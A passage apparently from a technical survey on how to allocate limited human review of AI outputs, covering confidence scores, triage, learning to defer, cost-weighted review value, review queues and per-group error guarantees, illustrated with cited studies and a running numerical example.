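Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. The proof accounts for this by dividing the acceptable chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson bound in the example rises to about 3.6% and no longer meets a 3% limit. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode tries every observed score as a threshold without dividing, so an operator who wants the guarantee should follow the proof.

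The guarantee also holds only if future inputs resemble the held-out ones and the model stays the same. It covers the released outputs as a whole, so the error rate in a small subgroup can still be well above the limit.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A classifier usually produces a probability for each label, which can serve as a confidence score. A language model writes free text, so operators have to build one.

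Token probability is the measure of a model's uncertainty that takes the least compute. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The operator can average these probabilities over the answer or take the lowest. A low value may only mean that the answer could be worded in several ways. To get a related score, P(True), the operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "true". This takes one extra pass through the model.

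Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Reviewers can get it from any commercial service, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples, and a triage rule can only choose between tied outputs at random. Mixing in a small amount of another model's token probabilities broke the ties and improved the ranking. Models also give high scores to wrong answers. The four systems in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* gave a confidence of 8 or higher to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers.

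Asking a model to pick the doubtful items from a list is less reliable than asking about each item separately. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) found that models often returned the wrong number of items and that their selections changed when the list was reordered.

Agreement between samples is often more informative than token probability. To measure it, the operator runs the same question several times and checks how often the answers match. Semantic entropy is a version of this method that first groups answers by meaning, so that different wordings count as agreement. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores on three models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers with each score.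 On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

Repeated sampling multiplies the computing required, and it misses mistakes that a model makes every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three open models questions about company filings and sampled eight more answers to each question. When all eight matched the original answer, that answer was wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

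Operators who run their own models can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A probe adds very little computation but needs labelled examples from the same task. When Wang trained probes on one set of financial questions and used them on another, their AUROC fell by between 0.07 and 0.16, which typically left it lower than that of the simpler scores.

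### How many errors triage catches

Wang's experiment gives the clearest picture of triage at realistic budgets because it reports the share of errors caught at several budget levels. It used financial questions with numerical answers, so a program could mark them. The models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer that the model gave in all eight repeats.

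| Model | Errors caught by P(True) at 10% / 20% / 30% review | Errors caught by a probe at 10% / 20% / 30% review | Confident errors caught at 20% review, P(True) / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% / 37% / 50% | 27% / 45% / 58% | 23% / 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% / 36% / 48% | 22% / 38% / 51% | 7% / 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% / 32% / 44% | 26% / 44% / 58% | 22% / 33% |

Reviewing a random 20% of outputs would catch 20% of errors, so P(True) caught between 1.6 and 1.9 times as many. The models were wrong on 30% to 40% of questions, so reviewing 20% of outputs could not catch every error, however well they were ranked. For Qwen, even a perfect ranking would catch only a third of the errors if 10% of outputs were reviewed.

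The last column is more worrying because P(True) was barely better than random selection at finding confident errors in two models, and much worse than random in Llama, where it caught only 7%. Triage can therefore make some errors less likely to reach a reviewer than uniform review would, which strengthens the case for spending part of the budget on randomly chosen outputs.

Gulati and Wunder found a similar advantage for probes on two sets of maths problems. They compared a probe with the probability that the same model assigned to "yes" when judging its own answer. When 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and problem set. The difference ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

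Despite its weaknesses, stated confidence is a better way to choose outputs for review than random selection. dela Cruz and colleagues had four language models classify 6,000 tweets about disasters and sent the 20% with the lowest stated confidence to a simulated reviewer who made no mistakes. The final labels were more accurate than when the reviewer checked a random 20%, for every model and disaster except one model on one cyclone. But almost every model reached 100% accuracy only when the reviewer checked all the tweets, so some of the most confident labels were wrong.

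Reviewers can also check the outputs on which two differently built systems disagree. In *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents fill in the same table of trial results from a medical paper. One reads the whole paper, and the other searches it for relevant pages. The cells where they disagreed, together with values that a separate check could not confirm, made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Correcting every error in those cells would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while correcting every error in a random selection of the same size would raise it to 93.0%.

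The largest improvement over stated confidence came from using earlier reviews as evidence. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used GPT-5-mini to decide when cancer patients had started a new line of treatment. Clinicians had already judged all 136 patients' records, so the researchers could simulate different review orders. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the group still had an uncorrected error:

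| Review order | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest evidence-based confidence first | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model rated its confidence at 8 or higher out of 10 for 96% of its decisions, so sorting by stated confidence mostly put patients with longer treatment histories first. Evidence-based confidence reflected how consistently clinicians had judged similar treatment changes and how often they had overturned the model's decisions on them. Sorting by this measure worked because the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of change, with those involving high-dose melphalan and a stem-cell transplant making up 9% of all changes but 34% of the errors.

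Evidence-based confidence was also better calibrated, which helped clinicians decide when to stop reviewing. Adding up each unreviewed patient's estimated chance of an error estimates how many errors remain. This estimate fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, when the actual figure was 2.1%. With stated confidence, it fell below 5% only after they had reviewed 84%.

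A high catch rate means little unless we also know what share of cases people reviewed. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), triage based on the Opus model alone caught 68.5% of would-be errors, and combining the model with other evidence raised this to 86.6%. But the share of cases sent to people also rose, from about 49% to 79%. Reviewing a random 79% of cases would have caught about 79% of the errors, so the combined method caught only 1.1 times as many errors as random review of the same share, compared with 1.4 times for the model alone.

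### Triage in the running example

Suppose the 1,000 least confident outputs in the example contain 245 of the 610 errors. Reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see, so they fix about 220 and leave about 390. Uniform review left 555 with the same budget. With a perfect ranking, reviewers would have seen all 610 errors and left 61.

The assumed ranking catches 40% of the errors at 10% review, four times as many as random selection. That is a larger multiple than in Wang's experiment or EviSearch, although a low overall error rate leaves more room to improve on random selection. Even so, 755 of the 1,000 reviewed outputs were already right, and 4.1% of the 9,000 unreviewed outputs are wrong.

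Reviewing every output in group B left 385 errors, slightly fewer than triage, and required no confidence scores. In this example, knowing an output's group is about as useful as knowing the model's confidence in it. Triage can still be used when the operator does not know which outputs belong to B.

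## Reviewing where a human improves the result most per unit of cost

Confidence-based triage sends reviewers the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, but a review improves an output only if the person is more likely to get it right than the model was. A doctor may do no better than the software on a blurred medical image, yet immediately spot an error in an image that the software classified with high confidence. An alternative is to prioritize the outputs that people would improve most per minute of review. This gives the same order as ranking by error probability if fix rates, harm rates and review times are the same for every output, but the order can differ if they vary.

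### Dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, wrote this choice as an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the model's loss on case x, for example 1 if its diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let f(x, k) be the loss when people spend k units of effort on the case, which could mean k minutes or k separate opinions. The planner divides the cases into a set S for the model alone and a set T for people, chooses an effort kₓ for each case in T, and tries to minimise

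(sum of g(x) over S) + (sum of f(x, kₓ) over T)

while keeping the total effort within the budget.

The problem is much simpler if every case in T gets the same effort, because the planner can then rank cases by a triage score, f(x, k) − g(x), which is the human loss minus the model loss. The model handles the cases with the highest scores and people handle those with the lowest. Automating some cases also frees effort for the others. If doctors can give an average of one opinion per case and the model handles half of the cases, each remaining case can have two opinions.

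Raghu and colleagues tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether the patient needed a specialist, and several doctors discussed each image to set the reference answer. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time. Using the algorithm for every image reduced this to 4%, and the best division of images between the algorithm and doctors reduced it to about 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on only about 5% of the images. Human review can therefore still help a model that beats people on average, but most reviews of a random sample would be wasted.

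Two further neural networks guided the choice between doctors and the algorithm for each new image. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other, and the other whether the algorithm would disagree with them. Ranking images by the difference between these predictions gave lower error than using only doctors or only the algorithm. Ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty also beat both, though by less. Ranking by the true difference in error, which is unknown in practice, did much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so most of the difficulty lies in estimating it.

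Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that a simple threshold is optimal. For any fixed model, and any limit on the share of cases that people can take, the best policy sends a case to a person when

(expected model loss) − (expected human loss) > t

This is the triage score with its sign reversed. The threshold t rises as reviewers become scarcer and is zero when they have time for every case they would improve.

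The human loss in this formula is the average loss across the people who might get the case, not the loss of their average opinion. Suppose the right score for an essay is 5, and one reviewer would give it 3 and another 7. Their average opinion is right, but either reviewer would be off by two points. Okati and colleagues show that a planner who uses the average opinion instead gets a biased estimate of the loss.

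### Learning to defer

Calculating the model's loss or the human's loss exactly requires the right answer, and the human's loss also requires the reviewer's answer. An operator has neither answer when deciding whether to ask for a review. Learning to defer means training a rule on past cases, where both answers are known, to predict whether the model or the human will do better on a new case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a method for classification. Each training example consists of an input, its correct label and the label an expert chose. The model has one output for each possible label and an extra output that means "defer".

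1. For every example, training raises the score of the correct label.
2. If the expert was right on that example, training also raises the score of "defer".
3. On a new input, the system picks the output with the highest score. If that is "defer", the expert decides.

With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, this produces the rule that minimises errors, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. Suppose the best label has a 70% chance of being right. If the expert's chance is 80%, the scores settle at 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for the label and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer", so the expert decides. If the expert's chance is 60%, the scores are 0.44 and 0.38, so the model's label is used. An operator can also add a cost for asking the expert, which can differ between inputs.

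Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep. But an organisation that buys its model from a supplier usually cannot retrain it. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged and learn only the deferral rule. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that favours deferring cases where the right label is uncertain and the expert is likely to handle that uncertainty better than the model. An input that is equally confusing for both stays with the model.

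Estimating the human loss is not always worthwhile. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies cascades, in which one model passes difficult inputs to a second. If the second model has the same error rate on every input, subtracting that rate does not change the order of the inputs, so the first model's confidence is enough to decide which ones to pass on. If the second model's error rate varies but nobody can predict how, a learned rule may rank inputs much as confidence does. The same reasoning applies when the second decision-maker is a person, so a learned rule has an advantage only if reviewers' error rates vary predictably between inputs.

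A more elaborate rule for choosing what to review can do worse than a simple one. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100 reviews and the cost of a false alarm at three. Their learned estimate of error risk, which combined six kinds of signal, ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But using it led to a cost equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule using confidence alone. Two versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than the 0.596 from adjusting the model's threshold to the costs and using no reviewers.

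The high cost of a miss explains much of the result. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, a prediction that the river is cool should be reviewed whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. The learned estimate came from 1,195 days of data with about 98 errors, which is little evidence for telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Using this estimate sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under the confidence rule. The costs were illustrative and the reviewers were simulated, but any operator worried about rare, serious errors has to estimate small probabilities from few examples.

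Collecting the examples also uses reviewer time. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that most methods do not include the cost of consulting experts during training. An organisation may already have review logs, but if an earlier rule selected which outputs to review, the logs cover only the kinds of output that rule flagged.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Yu and colleagues also derive a break-even point for reviewer accuracy. Handing a set of cases to reviewers raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on that set. In their river test, the break-even point was about 93%, so reviewers who were right 90% of the time would have made the results worse.

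In the running example, the model is right on 93.9% of all outputs but only 75.5% of the 1,000 least confident ones. A person who answers those 1,000 from scratch and is right 80% of the time would improve accuracy on them. The same person would lower accuracy by replacing the model's answers on a random sample. A good selection rule can therefore make use of reviewers who would not help under uniform review.

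This comparison assumes that the person replaces the model. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that combining the person's information with the model's can be better than choosing between them. In its example, a patient's vital signs narrow the answer to two equally likely possibilities, so a model given only those is right half the time. The patient's spoken medical history, which takes a person's time to collect, determines which of the two is right. A model given both is always right, but a system that hands the whole decision to the person loses the information in the vital signs. Reviewers who see the AI's output and correct it are closer to the combined system, if they use the output without simply accepting it.

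### Value per unit of cost

A rule that considers only the improvement treats a one-minute review and a one-hour review as equal. Park and colleagues, whose test of correctable errors appeared in the discussion of triage, define the value of a review as

review value = risk × correctability × impact / cost

Risk is the probability that the output is wrong, correctability is how easily a reviewer could fix it, impact is the harm the error would do, and cost is the reviewer's time. If correctability is the fix rate, every error is equally harmful and reviewers never damage correct outputs, then risk × correctability × impact / cost reduces to e·c/k, the expected gain per unit of cost for a random output from a subgroup.

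Suppose an operator considers a wrong drug dose as bad as 50 spelling mistakes. One output has a 10% chance of containing a wrong dose. Checking it takes four minutes, and a reviewer would correct a wrong dose 90% of the time, so its review value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 / 4 = 1.125 per minute. Another output has a 60% chance of containing a spelling mistake, which a reviewer would always correct in one minute, so its value is 0.6 per minute. The dose comes first, even though it is one-sixth as likely to be wrong and takes four times as long to check.

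Calibration matters more here than in confidence-based triage, where only the order of the scores affects the result. Suppose two reviews cost the same and the errors are equally harmful. The first output has a reported risk of 0.9 and a correctability of 0.5, and the second has 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying risk by correctability gives 0.45 and 0.48, so the second gets the review. But if the second output's true risk is 0.4, its value is only 0.24, and the review should have gone to the first, even though the reported risks ranked the two outputs correctly. Park and colleagues warn that the formula gives an expected benefit only if the risk is calibrated and the other factors are on meaningful scales.

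Unequal costs create another complication, known as the knapsack problem: choosing which items to pack when each has a weight and a value and the bag can hold only so much. Here the weights are review times and the bag is the budget. Sorting by value per minute is the obvious method, but it can leave time that no remaining review fits into. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and three outputs to choose from:

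| Output | Review time | Expected errors removed | Errors removed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 minutes | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Second | 5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Third | 5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Sorting by value per minute selects only the first output, which removes 0.36 and leaves four of the ten minutes unused. Reviewing the second and third outputs instead uses all ten minutes and removes 0.50.

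Such losses are small when the budget covers many reviews. If the reviewer works down the sorted list and stops at the first output that does not fit, the total falls short of the best possible by less than the value of that one output. For a team with 1,000 minutes and reviews of a few minutes each, this is a tiny share of the total. Sorting is exactly optimal if reviewers can finish a review in the next shift and each part of a review contributes in proportion to its length. Losses are more serious when the budget covers only a few long reviews, such as reviews of whole legal contracts in a single afternoon. An operator can then use a computer to compare complete combinations of reviews, which is practical when times are in whole minutes.

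Reviewing only part of an output can also reduce the cost. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, including novelty and clarity. An AI system scored all ten, and the researchers used a rule to select which aspects humans should also judge. In the rule's simplest form, the value of a human judgement depends on how much it varies in ways the AI score does not predict, and on how much that variation matters to the final score.

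A large gap between the AI and human scores does not by itself justify a review. If the AI's novelty score is always two points too high, the operator can subtract two points without a human reviewer. A human adds much more when the AI's score is right on average but nearly the same for every paper. On up to 3,408 conference submissions, human judgements on three aspects predicted the reviewers' average score nearly as well as judgements on all ten, with an average error at most 0.013 points higher. However, the researchers used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so the predictions would probably be less accurate with new reviewers.

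### Finding errors and removing them

In the test by Park and colleagues described earlier, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with a 20% budget. But ranking by risk left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% for ranking by review value.

The second rule achieved this by neglecting some kinds of error. In one detailed run it selected 93% of the wrong numbers, which a reviewer can replace with the right figure from the source, but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim. Those answers had a correctability score of only 0.09, because evidence can show that a claim goes too far without showing exactly what it should be. Park and colleagues had rated them twice as serious as wrong numbers, but this did not make up for the low score. Weighted by seriousness, the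 share of error left unreviewed rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

The size of the benefit depends on scores the researchers chose themselves. For each type of error, they rated whether the evidence identifies what needs correcting and whether there is one clear correction, then calculated correctability from the two ratings. Raising every rating by 0.2 eliminated the advantage: ranking by review value left 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk. When they changed the ratings at random by up to 0.3, ranking by review value still did better in 84% of trials.

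The outcome measure also did not count removing an overstated claim or adding a warning to it, though a real reviewer could do either. An operator could replace the assumed scores with records of how often past reviewers corrected each type of error and how long they took. These records would have to include the types that the rule currently ranks last, or their low initial scores would never be tested.

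### When outputs wait for review

A single batch with a fixed budget is a simplification, because in a live service outputs arrive continuously, the number of reviewers varies through the day, and flagged outputs wait in a queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures for mid-2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer a month.

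Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on a post's predicted harm. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and send those in between to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue that these borderline posts are not always the best ones to review. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm and the other half do 0.1 units of good. The average is zero, so the type is borderline, but keeping every post would allow an average of 0.05 units of harm per post. In another type, 90% of posts do 1 unit of good and 10% do 5 units of harm. These posts do good on average, so the platform keeps them all, which allows an average of 0.5 units of harm per post. Reviewing the second type therefore prevents ten times as much harm per post.

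Fixed thresholds also don't account for how many posts are already waiting, so they can create a backlog during a busy hour and leave reviewers with too little to do in a quiet one. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the loss that a review could prevent, over the time people would view the post, outweighs the delay it would cause. Their method estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the longest queue, with queue lengths adjusted for how hard each type is to review. A video may take longer to review than a text post, so types with different review speeds need separate queues.

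The cost of waiting can be calculated for a simple queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to experts. If each waiting question costs w per round and experts answer one question with probability μ in each round, adding a question to a queue of b others raises the total waiting cost by

w · (b + 1) / μ

as long as no more questions arrive. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an expert review costs 0.1, w is 0.01 and μ is 0.5. With an empty queue, waiting adds 0.02, so it is worth deferring any answer with an error probability above 12%. With nine questions waiting, it adds 0.2 and the threshold rises to 30%. The full method also allows for future arrivals, since a question that joins the queue now may delay a more important one later.

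The operator must learn the model's error rate at each confidence level while deciding which questions to defer. The system receives the correct answer only for questions it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. If the model's first few reviewed answers at one level happen to be right, the system may overestimate the model's accuracy there, stop deferring those questions, and never collect the evidence to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. The bound is low when there are few reviews, so the system defers more questions, and it rises towards the observed accuracy as reviews accumulate. They prove that the extra cost of not knowing the accuracies in advance grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the extra cost per question shrinks over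 time. The proof assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy stays the same.

When there are several reviewers or models, each can have its own capacity limit. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy gives each task to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", which is the value of that person's or model's limited capacity for other tasks. If a senior reviewer has a shadow price of 0.15 and an alternative has a shadow price of zero, the senior reviewer should get a task only if their expected accuracy on it is more than 15 percentage points higher.

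Wu and colleagues estimate the prices with a running count. If the senior reviewer should receive 10% of the tasks, each task they receive adds 0.9 to the count and each task that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.1, but the count never falls below zero. The price is proportional to the count, so after a run of assignments the reviewer needs a larger advantage to receive the next task.

The number of reviews needed to remove one more error can help an operator decide whether to employ more reviewers. In the running example with equal costs, the first 1,000 reviews cover all of B. Any further reviews go to A, where each removes 0.036 errors on average, so the operator must decide whether removing one more error is worth about 28 more reviews.

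### How the rule can abandon a costly group

Reviews in the group with the most errors may also take the longest. For example, correcting Bambara transcripts took about thirteen times as long as correcting German ones. In the running example, suppose a review in A still uses 1 unit of budget but a review in B uses k units. Each unit removes 0.036 errors when spent on A and 0.225/k when spent on B. The two are equal at k = 6.25, and above that, reviewing A removes more errors per unit of budget.

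| Cost of a review in B | Where the budget goes | Errors left | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All to B | 385 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 4 | All to B | 554 | 4% | 19.4% |
| 6 | All to B | 573 | 4% | 21.3% |
| 8 | All to A | 574 | 3.6% | 25% |

At a cost of 8, the rule puts the entire budget into A, whose outputs were already far more reliable. Spending it all on B instead would buy 125 reviews, lower B's error rate to 22.2%, and leave 582 errors in total. The efficient choice therefore leaves B's error rate unchanged to avoid eight more errors in a batch of 10,000.

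That choice may also rest on a bad estimate. If B's true error rate were 33% instead of 25%, the break-even cost would be 8.25 and the budget should go to B. A hundred reviews in B cannot reliably distinguish these two rates. Once reviewers stop checking B, they also stop collecting the data that could reveal the mistake or show that they had become faster. The 4% harm rate considered earlier would also change the decision, making B the better choice even at a cost of 8.

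Scoring individual outputs makes the result less extreme. At a cost of 8, reviewing an output in B does more good per unit of cost than reviewing a random one in A if the B output's chance of error is above 32%. Some outputs in B may exceed 32% even though the group's average is 25%, but the operator can find them only if the model's confidence or some other signal predicts errors well in B.

The operator can also use the impact term to give errors in B more weight, perhaps because the people in B have no other way to check the output. At a cost of 8, the whole budget would go back to B if each error in B counted as more than 1.28 errors in A. At a cost of 13, the weight would have to exceed 2.08. The weight changes when the budget switches between groups, but if items are selected at random within each group, the whole budget still goes to one group. An operator who wants to keep B's error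 rate below a certain level has to set that limit directly.

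## Reviewing to protect the group with the highest remaining error

An operator who wants to limit the error rate in group B can judge an allocation by its worst-group error instead of its total error. The argument for this is that the same people bear the errors repeatedly. Suppose everyone in the running example uses the service 20 times, so 450 people receive the outputs in A and 50 receive those in B. Without review, each person receives an average of 0.8 wrong outputs in A and 5 in B.

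When a review in B uses eight times as much of the budget as one in A, minimising total errors means spending the whole budget on A, which prevents 0.08 errors per person in that group. Spending it on B would leave eight more errors in the batch but prevent about 0.56 errors per person in B, seven times as many. This argument for reviewing B is weaker for a service that people use only once, because nobody's errors accumulate.

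An overall error rate can also be on target while every group's rate is off. In *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue that groups should share the burden of wrong decisions equally. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in a Florida county to predict who would reoffend within two years, leaving doubtful cases undecided. They set one threshold for everyone, aiming for 25% of the predictions of reoffending to be wrong. The overall rate was close to 25%, but it was below 25% for Black defendants and above 25% for everyone else.

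### The min-max allocation

The rule that makes the highest group error rate as low as possible is called min-max allocation. It works as follows:

1. Find the group with the highest error rate.
2. Review its outputs until its rate matches that of the next-worst group.
3. Divide further reviews between the tied groups so that their rates fall together, adding each new group as they reach its rate.
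4. Stop when the budget runs out.

In the running example, B starts at 25%. Each review in B lowers its rate by 0.0225 percentage points, so B reaches A's 4% after about 933 reviews. A review in A lowers A's rate by only 0.0004 points, because A is larger and a smaller share of its outputs is wrong. Keeping the rates equal takes about 56 reviews in A for every one in B, so nearly all of the last 67 reviews go to A. The final allocation is about 935 reviews in B and 65 in A, which leaves an error rate of 3.97% in each group and 397 errors in total.

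Once B's error rate falls below 4%, A has the highest rate, and min-max allocation gives no weight to further improvement in B. Compared with reviewing only B, it leaves about 15 more errors in B to lower A's rate by 0.03 percentage points, which few operators would want.

If each review in B takes 8 units of the budget, following the rule uses up the whole budget on B and still leaves B's error rate well above A's.

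The rule can also waste reviews on errors that reviewers cannot correct. Suppose a third group had 500 outputs, 40% of them wrong, and reviewers could correct only a tenth of its errors. Reviewing the whole group would use half the budget and leave its error rate at 36%, still the highest. The remaining reviews could not change the worst-group error, so the operator would need a second rule for allocating them, such as lowering the next-worst group's error rate.

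### Ceilings, minimum shares and equal coverage

Three other requirements can also protect a group, and each leads to a different allocation.

An error ceiling is a limit that no group's error rate may exceed. Once every group meets it, the operator can spend the rest of the budget on any aim. In the example, a 10% ceiling requires 667 reviews in B. A 3% ceiling requires 978 in B and 2,500 in A, which is about three and a half times the budget.

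A minimum review share guarantees that reviewers check at least a set percentage of every group, such as 5%, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate after review.

Equal coverage means that the model answers the same share of every group without review, as under uniform review.

The table compares these requirements when a review in B uses 1 unit of the budget and when it uses 8. After meeting the ceiling or the minimum share, the operator uses the rest of the budget to remove as many errors as possible.

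| Requirement | Error rate in A / B at cost 1 | Errors left | Error rate in A / B at cost 8 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors in total | 4.0% / 2.5% | 385 | 3.6% / 25% | 574 |
| Lowest worst-group error | 3.97% / 3.97% | 397 | 4.0% / 22.2% | 582 |
| No group above 10% | 4.0% / 2.5% | 385 | out of reach | – |
| At least 5% of each group reviewed | 3.8% / 12.6% | 470 | 3.8% / 23.9% | 577 |
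| Equal coverage | 3.6% / 22.8% | 555 | 3.8% / 23.7% | 578 |

When a review costs the same in both groups, the 10% ceiling adds no errors, because the allocation with the fewest errors already meets it. The minimum share adds 85 errors, because it requires 450 reviews in A. When a review in B costs 8 units, meeting the ceiling would take 5,333 units. The minimum share then adds only three errors and keeps reviewers collecting data on B, but it lowers B's error rate by only about one percentage point.

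### Why equal error and equal coverage conflict

To give both groups an error rate of 3.97%, reviewers have to check 93% of the outputs in B and 0.7% of those in A. If they check 10% of each group instead, B's rate stays more than six times A's.

Choosing more cleverly which outputs to review cannot resolve this conflict. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs in B and all are wrong. They correct 90, which lowers B's error rate to 16%, still four times A's rate before any review. Even if they checked all 10,000 outputs across both groups, they would miss a tenth of the errors, leaving error rates of 2.5% in B and 0.4% in A. When groups start with very different error rates, an operator with a limited budget has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

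Experiments show that a related kind of equality between groups can make results less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that a model gives to a person who makes the final choice. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to make the lists long enough that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer. Researchers in this field call that share "coverage", a different meaning from the one used here, and many of them considered a system fair if the share was the same for every group.

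Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people for three tasks: identifying an occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying one from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a voice. Some participants had no help, some saw ordinary prediction sets, and some saw sets that contained the right answer equally often for every group of people pictured, described or recorded. For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer. They then divided the largest figure by the smallest, so a result of 1 would mean the sets helped equally with every group.

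| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the help more unequal in all three tasks, although some results for individual groups were not statistically significant. If a model is less accurate for one group, that group's lists must be longer to contain the right answer as often as other groups' lists do, and longer lists are less useful. In the photograph task, the largest difference between groups in average list length rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

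*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on more datasets, with language models in place of the participants, and also found that benefits were more equal when list lengths, rather than coverage, were equal. The paper describes another proposed measure of fairness, the deferral gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of cases that the model hands over. In the running example, this gap is about 93 percentage points under min-max allocation. A gap that large could help B if review mainly corrects errors, or harm B if it mainly causes delay, so the operator also has to measure each group's remaining errors and delays.

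### Separate thresholds for each group

Min-max allocation, as calculated above, equalises error rates between groups when all outputs are counted, including those that reviewers have corrected. But if reviewers choose outputs at random, about 25% of the 65 or so unreviewed outputs in B are still wrong. To limit errors among unreviewed outputs, an operator can set a confidence threshold for each group.

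Rava and colleagues do this by converting the model's raw scores into R-values. An R-value estimates the share of decisions in a group that would be wrong if the system accepted every case scoring at least as high as the current one. Suppose the operator has 999 past cases from B with known outcomes. Of these, 29 scored at least as high as the new case but did not belong to the predicted class. The method adds one to each count, giving 30/1,000, or 3%. If 20% of new cases in B score at least that high, the R-value is 0.03/0.20 = 15%. If the limit is 10%, a person reviews the case. A case from A with the same raw score might have an R-value of 5%, so the system would decide it alone.

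On the Florida records, Rava and colleagues tested targets from 15% to 30% on 1,000 random splits of the data. R-values brought both racial groups to the target and left almost the same share of cases undecided as a single threshold did. They also used 32,561 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A single threshold missed the target for women, while R-values met it for both sexes but left slightly more cases undecided at some targets.

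Rava and colleagues prefer R-values partly because different thresholds for different groups can look discriminatory, whereas an R-value limit is the same for everyone. However, calculating an R-value still uses the person's group, so anyone who objects to using group information has the same reason to object to R-values.

### A guarantee for every group at once

R-values control the average error rate over repeated use. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, aim for a stronger guarantee: with 95% confidence, the error rate among unreviewed answers stays within the limit in every group at once. They arrange the groups in a tree, which might have all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom. The method then works as follows:

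1. Divide the acceptable chance of failure by the number of groups in the tree. With five groups and a 5% chance, each group gets 1%.
2. Starting at the bottom, find the loosest confidence threshold for each group at which an upper confidence bound on its error rate stays within the limit.
3. Set the threshold for each larger group using only the labelled examples that its subgroups did not release, because those are the cases it will have to handle.
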